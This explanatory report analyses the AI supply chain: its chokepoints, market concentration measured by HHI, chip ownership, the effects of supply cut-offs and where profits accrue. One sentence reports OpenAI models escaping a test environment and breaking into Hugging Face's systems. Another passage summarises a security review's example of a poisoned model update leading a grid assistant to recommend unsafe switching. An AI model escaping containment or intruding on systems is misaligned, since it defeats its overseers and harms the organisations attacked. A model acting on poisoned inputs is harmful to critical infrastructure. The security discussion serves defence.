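# Where AI capability and risk concentrate in the supply chain: chokepoints and diffused deployment

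## What are the layers of the AI supply chain, and what makes one a chokepoint?

The AI supply chain is the series of inputs used to build and run an AI system, together with the organisations that provide them. It begins with refined minerals and chipmaking machines, continues through chips, data centres and trained models, and ends with the products people use. Each step with its own suppliers and buyers is a layer. Layers nearer the raw inputs are upstream, and those nearer the final user are downstream. In a few layers, one firm or country provides nearly all of the world's supply, while in others anyone with an internet connection can download a copy of the product for free. A government that wants to prevent dangerous uses of AI, or to keep AI from a rival, has to choose where along the chain to act, and experts disagree about where it should.

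Analysts count the layers differently. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, count five: hardware, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, splits hardware into its parts and adds electricity and minerals. The longer list is more useful for finding points of control because "hardware" covers half a dozen separate markets.

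### One answer, traced upstream

When someone asks a chatbot to explain a tax form, they type the question into an application, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The application passes the question to a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build models for their own applications and also rent them out. IBM, for instance, rents OpenAI's models when a client's application needs a larger model, according to the dataset in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which was compiled from public documents on some 4,500 organisations. The model runs in a data centre, often one belonging to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which rents out computing power.

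Accelerator chips do the arithmetic in data centres, performing thousands of calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia originally sold for video games. Nvidia designs its accelerators, but other companies do most of the manufacturing. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the calculating circuits (the logic) and feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy. Packaging joins logic and memory into one device, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC does most of it. TSMC is also the typical firm in fabrication, the layer that turns blank silicon wafers into circuits. Printing the finest circuits requires a lithography machine that projects patterns onto the wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of these machines.

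All this equipment runs on electricity, which utilities and generating companies supply through regional grids. Chips, power plants and grid batteries also need refined minerals. One example is gallium, which chipmakers use in tiny amounts. Refineries recover it as a by-product of processing aluminium ore, and nearly all of the world's primary supply comes from China.

Cen and colleagues prefer to call the AI supply chain a network, because the same organisation can be supplier, customer and investor at once. ASML, for example, is far upstream of chatbots, yet it owns roughly 11 percent of Mistral AI, a French model developer, and is exploring the use of AI models in its own machines. "Upstream" and "downstream" therefore describe who supplies whom in a particular transaction, rather than a company's permanent position.

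### Training, inference and weights

Two activities use compute, the processing power that AI requires. Training makes a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights as it processes enormous quantities of data. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. Answering the question about the tax form took a moment of inference, using a model whose training ended before the application went on sale.

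Engineers measure compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this rule, a compute threshold, as the form of hardware-level control most directly embedded in existing law. A chip running continuously at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days.

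That is why developers train frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, on very large clusters. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take something like 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it afterwards may take only a few. The figure for running the model is for a single cluster. A company serving millions of customers needs far more, but a person or group with one purpose may not. Much of the argument over controlling AI stems from this gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the computing power needed to use it.

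Who can use a model depends on where its weights are. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access, so it can turn a customer away or close an account. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model once its developer publishes the weights, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba typically do. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive but not in an ordinary laptop's memory. Smaller open models run on laptops, but the largest need a handful of data-centre chips.

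### Four tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a layer where few suppliers control an input that buyers need and cannot soon replace, so that somebody can deny them access. The term owes its present currency in this field to Farrell and Newman, who argued in 2019, as Akimitsu recounts, that a state with jurisdiction over the central nodes of a global network can use them to shut adversaries out. Four tests follow from the definition:

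1. Few suppliers provide the input.
2. Buyers have no ready substitute.
3. A supplier, or a government with authority over it, can exclude a particular buyer and make the refusal stick.
4. Rivals need years to enter.

Market share, the usual measure of concentration, is relevant only to the first. A monopolist has little leverage over customers who could switch to a substitute within a month.

The EUV lithography machine comes closest to fully qualifying as a chokepoint. ASML's *Our products* describes the technology as "unique to ASML", and no competitor disputes this. The case is a little weaker on substitutes, because older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines offer a limited alternative for some chips. Chipmakers can use them to make more advanced chips by exposing the same layer of the wafer repeatedly, but this adds steps. China has begun to produce DUV machines, according to The Straits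 Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The plan was for about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027, though the newspaper's source conceded that the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

Exclusion is straightforward because an EUV machine is a large physical object from a known factory, and export controls already cover it. A government can restrict servicing as well as sales, which gives it some control over machines already delivered. ASML's own history is the best evidence of how long entry takes. ASML's *Making EUV* dates the first EUV images in the Netherlands to 1990 and the start of the company's programme to 1997. ASML shipped the first machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. Even when it already had the technology and some 5,100 suppliers, ASML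 took almost ten years to get the next generation to a customer in full specification.

Chinese firms are trying to shorten that path. One of them, Langdao Silex, recently unveiled a prototype EUV light source, one component of an EUV machine, and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that experts doubted China could develop a viable machine within a decade, though they may be wrong about the timing because the programme is secretive. China's EUV prototype had produced no chips as of August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The barrier around lithography has held, but Chinese firms can make other chipmaking tools. James also notes that they now outsell KLA, a large American supplier, in etching and deposition equipment.

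Electricity is also scarce. A typical new American generator waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, Akimitsu reports, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. No data centre can do without power. But many companies generate it, from gas, coal, uranium, wind and sunlight, and a developer whom one utility turns down can apply to another or build somewhere else. No single firm or state can cut a chosen AI company off from electricity everywhere, or use the shortage to shut out a rival abroad. The shortage slows everyone who builds data centres and may well decide who expands first. Electricity is therefore a severe bottleneck, but it fails the first and third tests.

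A frontier model stops being a chokepoint once people can download it, because its developer can no longer exclude anyone from using it. This is true even though few organisations can train such a model and entry is expensive. Before release, the developer can refuse access to anyone. Afterwards, it can withhold the next version but cannot recall copies of this one. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He adds that even if a model had never been released, a state probably could not prove to other states that it had deleted every copy. After release, the only remaining control is over the chips that run the model, and a few chips are much harder to track than ten thousand.

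Most other layers lie between these cases. Nvidia's customers have written their software for CUDA, the company's programming platform, and cloud customers who leave may face fees for moving their data out, as Gambacorta and Shreeti describe. These barriers keep rivals small, but a determined buyer with enough money can overcome them, so they are more effective at raising prices than at denying access.

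### Where capability, profit and harm part company

Economists call the gain from such barriers rent, meaning profit above what a supplier needs to stay in the business, earned because rivals cannot enter. Company accounts do not list rent separately. ASML reported a gross margin of 52.8 percent for 2025, meaning that about half its sales revenue remained after the direct cost of what it sold. From that half, it spent €4.7 billion on research, against sales of €32.7 billion. Some of the margin therefore pays for developing the next machine, and only what remains after such spending and a fair return to investors could be rent.

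People discussing who "controls" AI often confuse where a capability is made, where the profit is earned, and where harm occurs. The first two can be entirely different places, and a country can have the power to deny an input without earning much from selling it. In 2024 China banned gallium exports to the United States, although gallium refiners earn next to nothing from the AI boom because the metal makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost.

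Cen and colleagues trace many worries about AI to control being concentrated at the top of the supply chain while use and risk spread at the bottom. When a swindler uses an open-weight model to write letters to pensioners, the harm occurs several layers away from anyone who made or sold a chip. But danger can arise before a model reaches end users. In July 2026, according to press reports in the same dataset, OpenAI models, some not yet on sale, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Risk can also start at one layer and appear at another, since every application built on a flawed model inherits the flaw. A measure aimed at market power, capability or harm may not address the other two. For example, breaking up a monopoly might lower prices while making capability easier to get.

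### Two views of control

On the chokepoint view, governments can control dangerous AI capability by controlling its scarce inputs. Frontier training takes thousands of advanced chips, which are made in a few factories that depend on machines from a single firm. Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, where inspectors could find it, and that tracking new chips as they leave the factory is easier than finding chips already sold. He concludes that governments should act before a dangerous model is trained, because afterwards they would have to watch every small cluster able to run it. Short of a ban, they could use the same monitoring to slow development or to check that developers use particular safety techniques. People who hold this view can accept that the advantage is temporary and treat that as a reason to use it soon.

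The diffusion view holds that capability spreads too quickly and easily for upstream controls to last. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others repeat it with less compute. They may also train a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, a shortcut called distillation. Weights leak or their owners publish them, and buyers who lose access to an input start working on a replacement, as China has with lithography. Many harms may not require the best model available. On this view, upstream controls burden many legitimate users and only briefly delay dangerous ones. Effort would be better spent where AI is used, on securing computer systems, screening purchases of hazardous materials, catching fraud, and preparing society for capabilities that will arrive anyway.

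The two sides agree on much of the mechanism. Barnett himself lists cheaper training, training spread over many small clusters, and released weights among the things that would defeat control. They disagree about speed, and the evidence on that is imprecise. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the lower rate, a training run that occupies 10,000 GPUs today would fit on ten in a little over six years; at the higher rate, that would happen in about twenty months. An inspection regime could be built in six years, but very likely not in twenty months. The most capable models will also improve in that time, so it matters whether a danger comes from a fixed level of ability, which cheap training eventually reaches, or from being ahead of everyone else's defences.

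The chokepoint view is more likely to be right if dangerous capabilities appear first in models trained on very large clusters and stay limited to those models for years, and if excluded buyers fall behind and do not catch up. The diffusion view is more likely to be right if open-weight models match the frontier within months, if developers train capable models on small or scattered clusters, or if people do serious harm with models several generations old.

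## How concentrated is each layer, and what happens when supply is cut?

Of the tests for a chokepoint, the number of suppliers is the easiest to measure. Economists and competition authorities mostly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They take each supplier's share of the market in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A hundred suppliers with one percent each score 100. High-bandwidth memory, with its three makers, falls in between. Akimitsu gives the leader about 57 percent. If the other two have 22 and 21 percent, the sum is

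57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

which is the index he reports. He does not publish the two smaller shares, but with the leader at 57 percent, only a nearly even division of the rest gives that total.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, here 2.4. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen units came from the same supplier, here 42 percent. American competition agencies call a market with an index above 1,800 highly concentrated, down from 2,500 in their 2010 guidelines.

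Akimitsu places the whole supply chain on this scale, mostly with figures from 2025 and mid-2026. The last column below, calculated from the shares he reports, shows how many times their current output the remaining suppliers would have to produce if the largest one stopped.

| Layer | Counted by | Largest share | HHI | Output needed from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | firm | 19% | about 1,150 | 1.2 times |
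| Cloud | firm | 21–29% | 1,410 | 1.3–1.4 times |
| High-bandwidth memory | firm | 57% | 4,174 | 2.3 times |
| Advanced packaging | firm | 90% | 8,100 | 10 times |
| EUV lithography | firm | 100% | 10,000 | no others exist |
| Gallium | country | 99% | 9,804 | 100 times |

The range for cloud follows from the three largest providers' combined share of 63 percent and the index's formula. Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers that his sources name and treats the remainder as many tiny firms, so his figures are lower bounds. Some use only one supplier's share, such as the 8,100 for packaging, which is TSMC's 90 percent squared. The gallium figure comes from official American statistics, while he labels the model and cloud figures as proxies.

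### Firms and countries

The model layer is much more concentrated by country than by firm. For frontier models released in 2025, the last full year, the index is about 490 by firm. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in that year's sample and American ones 68, and those two shares alone put the index by country at about 4,040. The country index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026 because nearly all the developers are now American or Chinese, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models, up to July.

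A sample that includes 164 frontier models from one year defines "frontier" loosely. It also gives a middling model the same weight as the best, so the count shows who is active more than who leads. Still, the difference between concentration by company and by country matters to anyone worried about losing access. A company turned away by one American developer can go to another, but if the US government barred all of them from serving it, the company would have to rely mainly on Chinese developers.

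### Does concentration rise upstream?

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises further upstream. The table seems to support this, but its last row measures concentration by country and the others measure it by firm. Combining firms into a national total raises the index. Two firms with 10 percent each contribute 200 separately but 400 combined. Chinese gallium refiners may well compete with one another on price, so the 9,804 and the 1,150 measure different things. That competition doesn't help a buyer facing an export ban, because one government licenses all the refiners.

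The claim is weaker when countries are compared with countries and firms with firms. By country, the index for models (5,539) is not far below that for cobalt refining (6,241) and far above that for copper mining (1,206). By firm, concentration does rise from models through chip-design software (2,030), memory and packaging to lithography, but Akimitsu has no firm-level figures for minerals. For some steps he gives only a combined share, with five firms supplying 70 percent of chipmaking equipment and five supplying 90 percent of silicon wafers. He calls both steps near-chokepoints, but if the five firms were equal in size, the indices could be as low as 980 and 1,620, both under the American threshold. A single firm has 86 percent of AI accelerators, so the index for that step is at least 7,396. Upstream, a few steps are extremely concentrated, and those between them are fairly ordinary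 oligopolies.

The low figure for models may not represent the wider market because it comes from one platform, OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. It excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and the developers it includes chose a service built for switching between models.

Measuring concentration by revenue gives another result. In August 2026 The Business Times, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, and Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported annualised sales for the two largest independent developers. Assuming all other developers together earn $20 billion, OpenAI has 32 percent of revenue, Anthropic 52 percent and the rest 16 percent, and the first two alone bring the index to more than 3,700. Axios has since reported a much higher figure for OpenAI, in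 *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. With that figure, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, but the index rises only to about 3,800. The other developers would then have to earn about $90 billion together for the index to fall below 1,800.

No auditor has confirmed these revenues, and the Reuters and Axios figures come from unnamed sources. The figures are also from different dates, which matters because Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. The two companies count revenue differently too. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic counts the full price of Claude services sold through cloud companies as its own revenue, while before 2026 OpenAI counted only 20 percent of comparable sales.

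The low usage figure and the high revenue figure can both be right. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, but a developer who sends ten routine requests to a cheap model and one hard request to an expensive one adds mostly to the cheap model's usage and the expensive model's revenue. The usage figure is more useful to someone who has lost access to a supplier, because it suggests that substitutes exist for much routine work, though it does not show that they exist for the hardest tasks.

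### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

For cloud computing, Akimitsu had to use shares of revenue in place of installed machines. Epoch AI has estimated the machines themselves, converting each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator. Its *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the share of the world's AI compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers", at 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* places Google first, with roughly a quarter of the total, and Meta at about a tenth. If no owner outside the five is very large, those shares imply an HHI between 1,150 and 1,500, which agrees well with Akimitsu's 1,410.

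Nobody publishes a register of chips, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI starts with chip sellers' reported revenue and estimated prices. It then divides Nvidia's sales among buyers using the company's own statements and analysts' estimates of what each buyer bought. Nvidia attributes about half of its data-centre revenue to its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI checks the results against reported capital spending, but does not separately model chips smuggled into China.

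The use of AI compute is less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and inference took up only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest went to weaker language models, open-weight models, image and video generation, biology, robotics, and the systems that choose which posts and ads people see.

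Epoch AI later estimated the computing capacity of individual laboratories, giving ranges meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure. In H100-equivalents, OpenAI had about 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million), Google DeepMind 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million), Anthropic 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) and Meta's laboratory 1.0 million (0.61 to 1.64 million). The ranges overlap so much that the order is uncertain. Adding xAI's 600,000 to 700,000 brings the total of the central estimates to about 6.2 million, nearly two-fifths of the roughly 16 million then in operation.

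These figures partly support the chokepoint view. Monitoring the five largest owners of AI compute would cover seven-tenths of the world's total, but monitoring only the five leading laboratories would miss more than half. The laboratories' share is growing, however. In Epoch AI's illustration, which it calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Within five years they would use about 80 percent.

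OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Some suppliers are also competitors. Google builds rival models, and Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data centres built by xAI, another rival. Another company can therefore cut off even a leading laboratory's computing capacity, at least when the laboratory's contracts run out.

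### Mapping who depends on whom

A dataset compiled by Cen and colleagues gives a better indication than market shares of which organisations rely on one another. The researchers began with 36 model developers and searched Google, month by month from November 2022, for news of each one's partnerships, investments, acquisitions and similar dealings. They used a language model to extract relationships between pairs of organisations from the more than 13,000 documents returned. After merging variant names and dropping organisations that appeared fewer than three times, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Of the 50 extracted relationships they tried to check by hand, 45 matched the source in every detail, four could no longer be checked, and one listed a completed deal as a proposal.

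The team also calculated an HHI, but from each company's share of documented relationships. Converted to the 10,000-point scale, it is about 200 for the whole network of companies, 540 for computing hardware, 360 for models and 260 for data. These values are much lower than Akimitsu's because a contract worth billions and a small pilot project can each count as one link. The ranking is more informative, and it does show hardware as more concentrated than models. Whether concentration is rising depends on the measure. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is, because the best-connected tenth of organisations hold a growing share of all links. But the inverse of their HHI has trended upwards, which indicates falling concentration.

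Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are the most central organisations. Google has the most links, and Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps. But the fifteen organisations with the most links were all among the 36 that the search started from. Searching for an organisation by name every month for four years will turn up many documents that mention it, so the ranking may partly reflect the choice of starting names. The researchers acknowledge that their coverage is densest around model developers, so the ranking is weak evidence about other organisations.

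Counting links also misses the typical chokepoint. ASML has few links because it sells to only a handful of chipmakers, but no advanced chip is made without its machines. A score that accounts for the direction of supply is better at identifying such companies. When Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by how far upstream they are, TSMC came first, followed by the chip designer Groq and several companies that rent out computing power. The search did not start from any of the top six.

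### Why a cut-off matters more than a price rise

A supplier with few rivals can raise its price or refuse to sell. How much a price rise hurts depends on the input's share of the buyer's costs. If a manufacturer uses x units of an input at price p to make a product that costs C, the cost share is

θ = px / C

and a one percent rise in p adds θ percent to C. If the price rises to k times its old level and the manufacturer goes on using the same amount, the cost of the product rises by θ(k − 1). Suppose gallium makes up 0.01 percent of the cost of a chip. A tenfold price then adds 0.0001 × 9, or 0.09 percent. On a device that costs $10,000 to make, a dollar's worth of gallium becomes ten dollars' worth, and hardly anybody notices. Servers are at the other extreme. Akimitsu cites an estimate that they account for 60 percent of the total cost of a large data centre, so doubling their price would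 raise that total by 60 percent.

If suppliers refuse to sell gallium, a manufacturer that has none and whose design has no substitute for it can't make any devices, however much money it has. It loses a $10,000 product for lack of a one-dollar ingredient. Akimitsu therefore argues that the danger of concentrated mineral supply is losing access to the minerals, and that higher prices hardly matter.

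China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and included both in its 2024 ban on sales to the United States. Farrell and Newman call such a denial of access the chokepoint effect. As Akimitsu recounts, they pair it with a panopticon effect, in which a state at the centre of a network can gather information from whatever passes through. A licensing scheme may provide both effects to some degree if applicants have to disclose who will use the metal. Because the metals make up such a tiny share of costs, a country that stops selling them also gives up little revenue. The United States uses its own position in much the same way through its rules on chip exports.

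The effects were more modest than the missing-ingredient argument suggests. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply, but Akimitsu records no chip factory closing. The existence of a market price outside China also means that someone there was still selling. A buyer who stands to lose $10,000 of output can pay a dealer in a third country a hundred times the usual price, or stockpile in advance at little expense. The small cost share therefore makes a cut-off potentially devastating but also easy to evade, unless the state that imposes it can police resale.

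The ban also gave other countries a reason to start producing gallium again. They would not need new mines, because gallium is a by-product of processing bauxite and zinc. Western countries already refine about a third of the world's alumina, the material from which smelters make aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. One study that Akimitsu cites estimates that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current output. Since 2023, companies have announced recovery projects in six countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea. These projects may not lead to production, and a Chinese producer could again undercut a newcomer until it fails, so Akimitsu favours guaranteed purchases or a minimum price.

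Much of the concentration in minerals comes from refining. China holds about 1 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt. It holds 32 percent of graphite reserves and does 93 percent of the processing. Other countries could build refineries, given time and money. Akimitsu considers tungsten and rare earth processing the hardest cases, because the available substitutes perform much worse and nobody could build new capacity quickly.

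### If Taiwan stopped supplying chips

Supply can be cut without anyone making it a policy. Akimitsu, citing a 2021 study, puts 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication in Taiwan, though factories that have opened elsewhere since then may have lowered that share. An earthquake, a blockade or a war could halt most of that production, and to the extent that TSMC also packages chips on the island, the same event would halt packaging too. Akimitsu's index scores each step separately, so it does not account for the possibility that both fail together.

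There is good evidence from other industries that such shocks spread. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), as Akimitsu reports, found that natural disasters that hit suppliers caused large losses for their customers, mainly when the input was specific and hard to replace. Advanced chips are about as specific and hard to replace as any input.

The effect on AI would be uneven, though, because chips last. Data centres would keep running the chips they have, and people would keep using models that developers had already trained, but the supply of compute would stop growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so if deliveries had stopped on 1 January, the world would have ended the year with a third of the compute it actually had. Developers planning larger training runs would have felt the shortage within months, while someone using an existing chatbot for letters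 and spreadsheets might hardly have noticed.

Cutting off the supply of chips made in Taiwan would be a poor way to deny AI to anyone in particular, because every buyer would lose them at the same time, including the governments that most want to keep them from a rival.

### When a shared cloud or model fails

Cloud computing and models score lowest on Akimitsu's scale, but failures there take effect soonest. When a cloud provider goes down, its customers' applications stop within seconds, whereas a missing shipment of gallium might cause trouble months later. A market-wide HHI is also a poor guide to an individual customer's exposure. An HHI of 1,410 means there is about a 14 percent chance that two randomly chosen dollars of cloud spending go to the same provider, but a hospital that runs all its systems on one provider effectively faces an HHI of 10,000.

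*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes two ways that failures can spread. In a common-mode failure, otherwise independent organisations fail together because they share a component, such as a model, a cloud service or a software update. In a cascade, a failure in one organisation causes the next. The two can combine. In the review's invented but realistic example, an electricity grid operator uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts an update to the model, or one of the documents the assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An engineer under time pressure accepts it, which strains neighbouring parts of the grid. Other automated tools reuse the same false information while people are still working out what went wrong.

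Buying from several sellers protects an organisation only if those sellers do not depend on the same supplier further upstream, and customers often cannot tell whether they do. Cen and colleagues found that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Someone who bought one service from OpenAI and another that relied on such a licence might believe they had a backup, when both services depend on OpenAI's models. In the same data, one or two supply relationships connect Google to each of 1,019 other organisations. These links range from essential computing power to minor products, so not all of the organisations would stop working if Google did.

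An organisation with its own copy of an open-weight model does not depend on the developer's servers and can move to another cloud provider if its first one fails. But a flaw in a popular open model stays in the copies that people have already downloaded. Such a flaw is harder to notice than an outage, because a corrupted model may keep giving confidently worded answers, and the organisations that rely on it may not discover for some time that they all have the same problem.

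## Which layers keep the profits?

Gallium refiners could halt a chip factory, yet they earn almost nothing from AI, so being able to cut off supply doesn't reliably lead to high profits. Profit depends on how suppliers divide what the final customer pays. Chips, data centres and models are complements, meaning each is nearly worthless to a chatbot's user without the others. Suppose the user pays $100 for the combination, and each of the three costs $20 to provide. If many companies offer data centres and models, competition keeps those prices near $20, and a lone chip supplier can charge $60 and keep the extra $40 as economic rent. If chips later become plentiful while data centres run short, the $40 goes to the owners of data centres, even if their data centres are no better than before.

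Rent therefore goes to the scarcest complement, which in AI has changed almost every year. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, traces the changes through share prices. Nvidia's share price jumped in 2023. In 2024, as power became the bottleneck, shares in the electricity generator Vistra and the turbine maker GE Vernova more than doubled. In 2025, shares in several makers of memory and storage gained over 200 percent. The analysts call these sweeping generalisations, and share prices reflect investors' expectations as well as companies' earnings.

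A high market share does not prove that a supplier earns excess profits. Nishball and colleagues report that memory prices rose sixfold in about a year because demand rose, while the same few companies dominated the market throughout. TSMC, which has a near-monopoly on advanced packaging, could have raised its prices substantially but had not. Prices also depend on customers' alternatives. In a SemiAnalysis survey, specialised AI cloud companies paid about twice as much as the largest clouds for one Nvidia network switch, because the largest clouds have engineers who can build networks from other firms' parts.

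### When every supplier adds a margin

If two monopolists stand one behind the other, each adds a margin, and both they and their customers end up worse off than if the two had merged. Economists call this double marginalisation. Suppose a chip supplier has costs of $20 a unit, a cloud company rents the chips out at no further cost, and customers buy q = 100 − p units at price p. A single company doing both jobs would choose p to maximise

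(p − 20)(100 − p)

which gives a price of $60, sales of 40 units and a profit of $1,600.

If the chip supplier and the cloud company are separate firms, the supplier charges w, and the cloud company treats w as its cost and sets p = (100 + w)/2. Knowing this, the supplier earns most by charging $60. The cloud company then charges $80 and sells only 20 units. The supplier earns $800 and the cloud company $400, for a total of $1,200. A third monopolist in the chain would raise the price to $90 and halve sales again.

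The memory in Nvidia's newest servers may be an example of this. Memory makers have raised their prices to Nvidia, which adds its own margin when it resells the memory. Nishball and fellow analysts estimate Nvidia's cost at around $10 a gigabyte and think it could reasonably take a gross margin of 60 percent, which implies a price of $25.

Companies can avoid double marginalisation by merging the two stages or by writing contracts that do not charge for each extra unit. Anthropic has done the second in its largest contracts. It plans to spend $111 billion with Google's cloud business, $110 billion with Amazon's and $31 billion with Microsoft's "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Once Anthropic has committed the money, another hour on reserved machines costs it little or nothing, so the cloud company's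 margin no longer discourages use. This probably makes the problem weaker in AI than in the textbook case, but the developer risks paying for machines it turns out not to need.

### Economies of scale and the number of rivals

Korinek and Vipra, economists whose work Gambacorta and Shreeti cite, argued in *Concentrating intelligence* (2025) that economies of scale and scope push the model layer towards a few firms. If training costs F and each unit of use costs c, the average cost of q units is

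F/q + c

so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Economies of scope come from using one model for many purposes. A general model can draft contracts and write software, while a developer that serves only lawyers has to recover its training costs from lawyers.

Spending in 2025 fits the argument well. According to figures Epoch AI collected, Anthropic spent about 91 cents on computing for research and training for each dollar of revenue. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, spent about $2.70 and $6.80 respectively. Anthropic's total was still more than ten times either of theirs, even after allowing for the shorter periods their figures cover. The comparison is rough because the Chinese figures come from stock-exchange listing documents and Anthropic's from press reports of its projections, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the figures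 were off by a good deal.

Yet rivals such as China's six leading AI firms keep releasing models, although Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the six together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Rivals survive partly because models become outdated quickly. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), a finance newsletter's reading of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, highlights the company's disclosure that models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Developers therefore have to pay F repeatedly, which favours rich firms, but each new generation of models also gives challengers another chance to compete.

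This competition affects the leaders. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. So far, Korinek and Vipra's argument fits the distribution of revenue better than it fits the number of developers. But that number may overstate how competitive the market is, because investors are covering the losses of many of these companies.

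### Margins in company accounts

Operating margin is what remains of gross margin after the costs of research, marketing and administration. Model developers' operating margins are far below their gross margins because they count most of the cost of making a model as research.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates the gross figure for Anthropic from the prospectus. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats them as press-reported rather than filed. The operating margins below follow from the revenues and costs in these sources and Epoch AI's figures.

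| Layer | Company and period | Gross margin | Operating margin | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, 2025 | 53% | below 39% | company accounts |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, about 2024 | over 70% | — | company press release |
| Models | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 85% | about −5% | prospectus; interim results, normally unaudited |
| Models | OpenAI, 2025 | — | −160% | leaked accounts |
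| Models | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | at most 28% | about −490% | listing documents |
| Models | Z.ai, first half of 2025 | at most 67% | about −1,060% | listing documents |

The upper limit on ASML's profit margin is its gross margin minus its research spending, before deducting administrative costs. The gross figures for MiniMax and Z.ai deduct only the cost of the computing used to serve customers.

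Prices and costs are a better guide than company-wide margins to AI profits in memory, chip fabrication and cloud computing, because Samsung, TSMC, Amazon and Microsoft all earn a great deal outside AI. High-bandwidth memory rose from 52 percent of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so memory makers are taking a growing share of what chip designers spend on components. Cloud computing rents have also risen, with Nishball and colleagues finding that the price of a one-year H100 contract had climbed 40 percent from its low in October 2025.

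The big cloud companies pass much of what they earn straight to the suppliers of chips and buildings. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Whether this investment proves profitable will depend on what the companies earn from the machines over several years.

### One dollar, followed upstream

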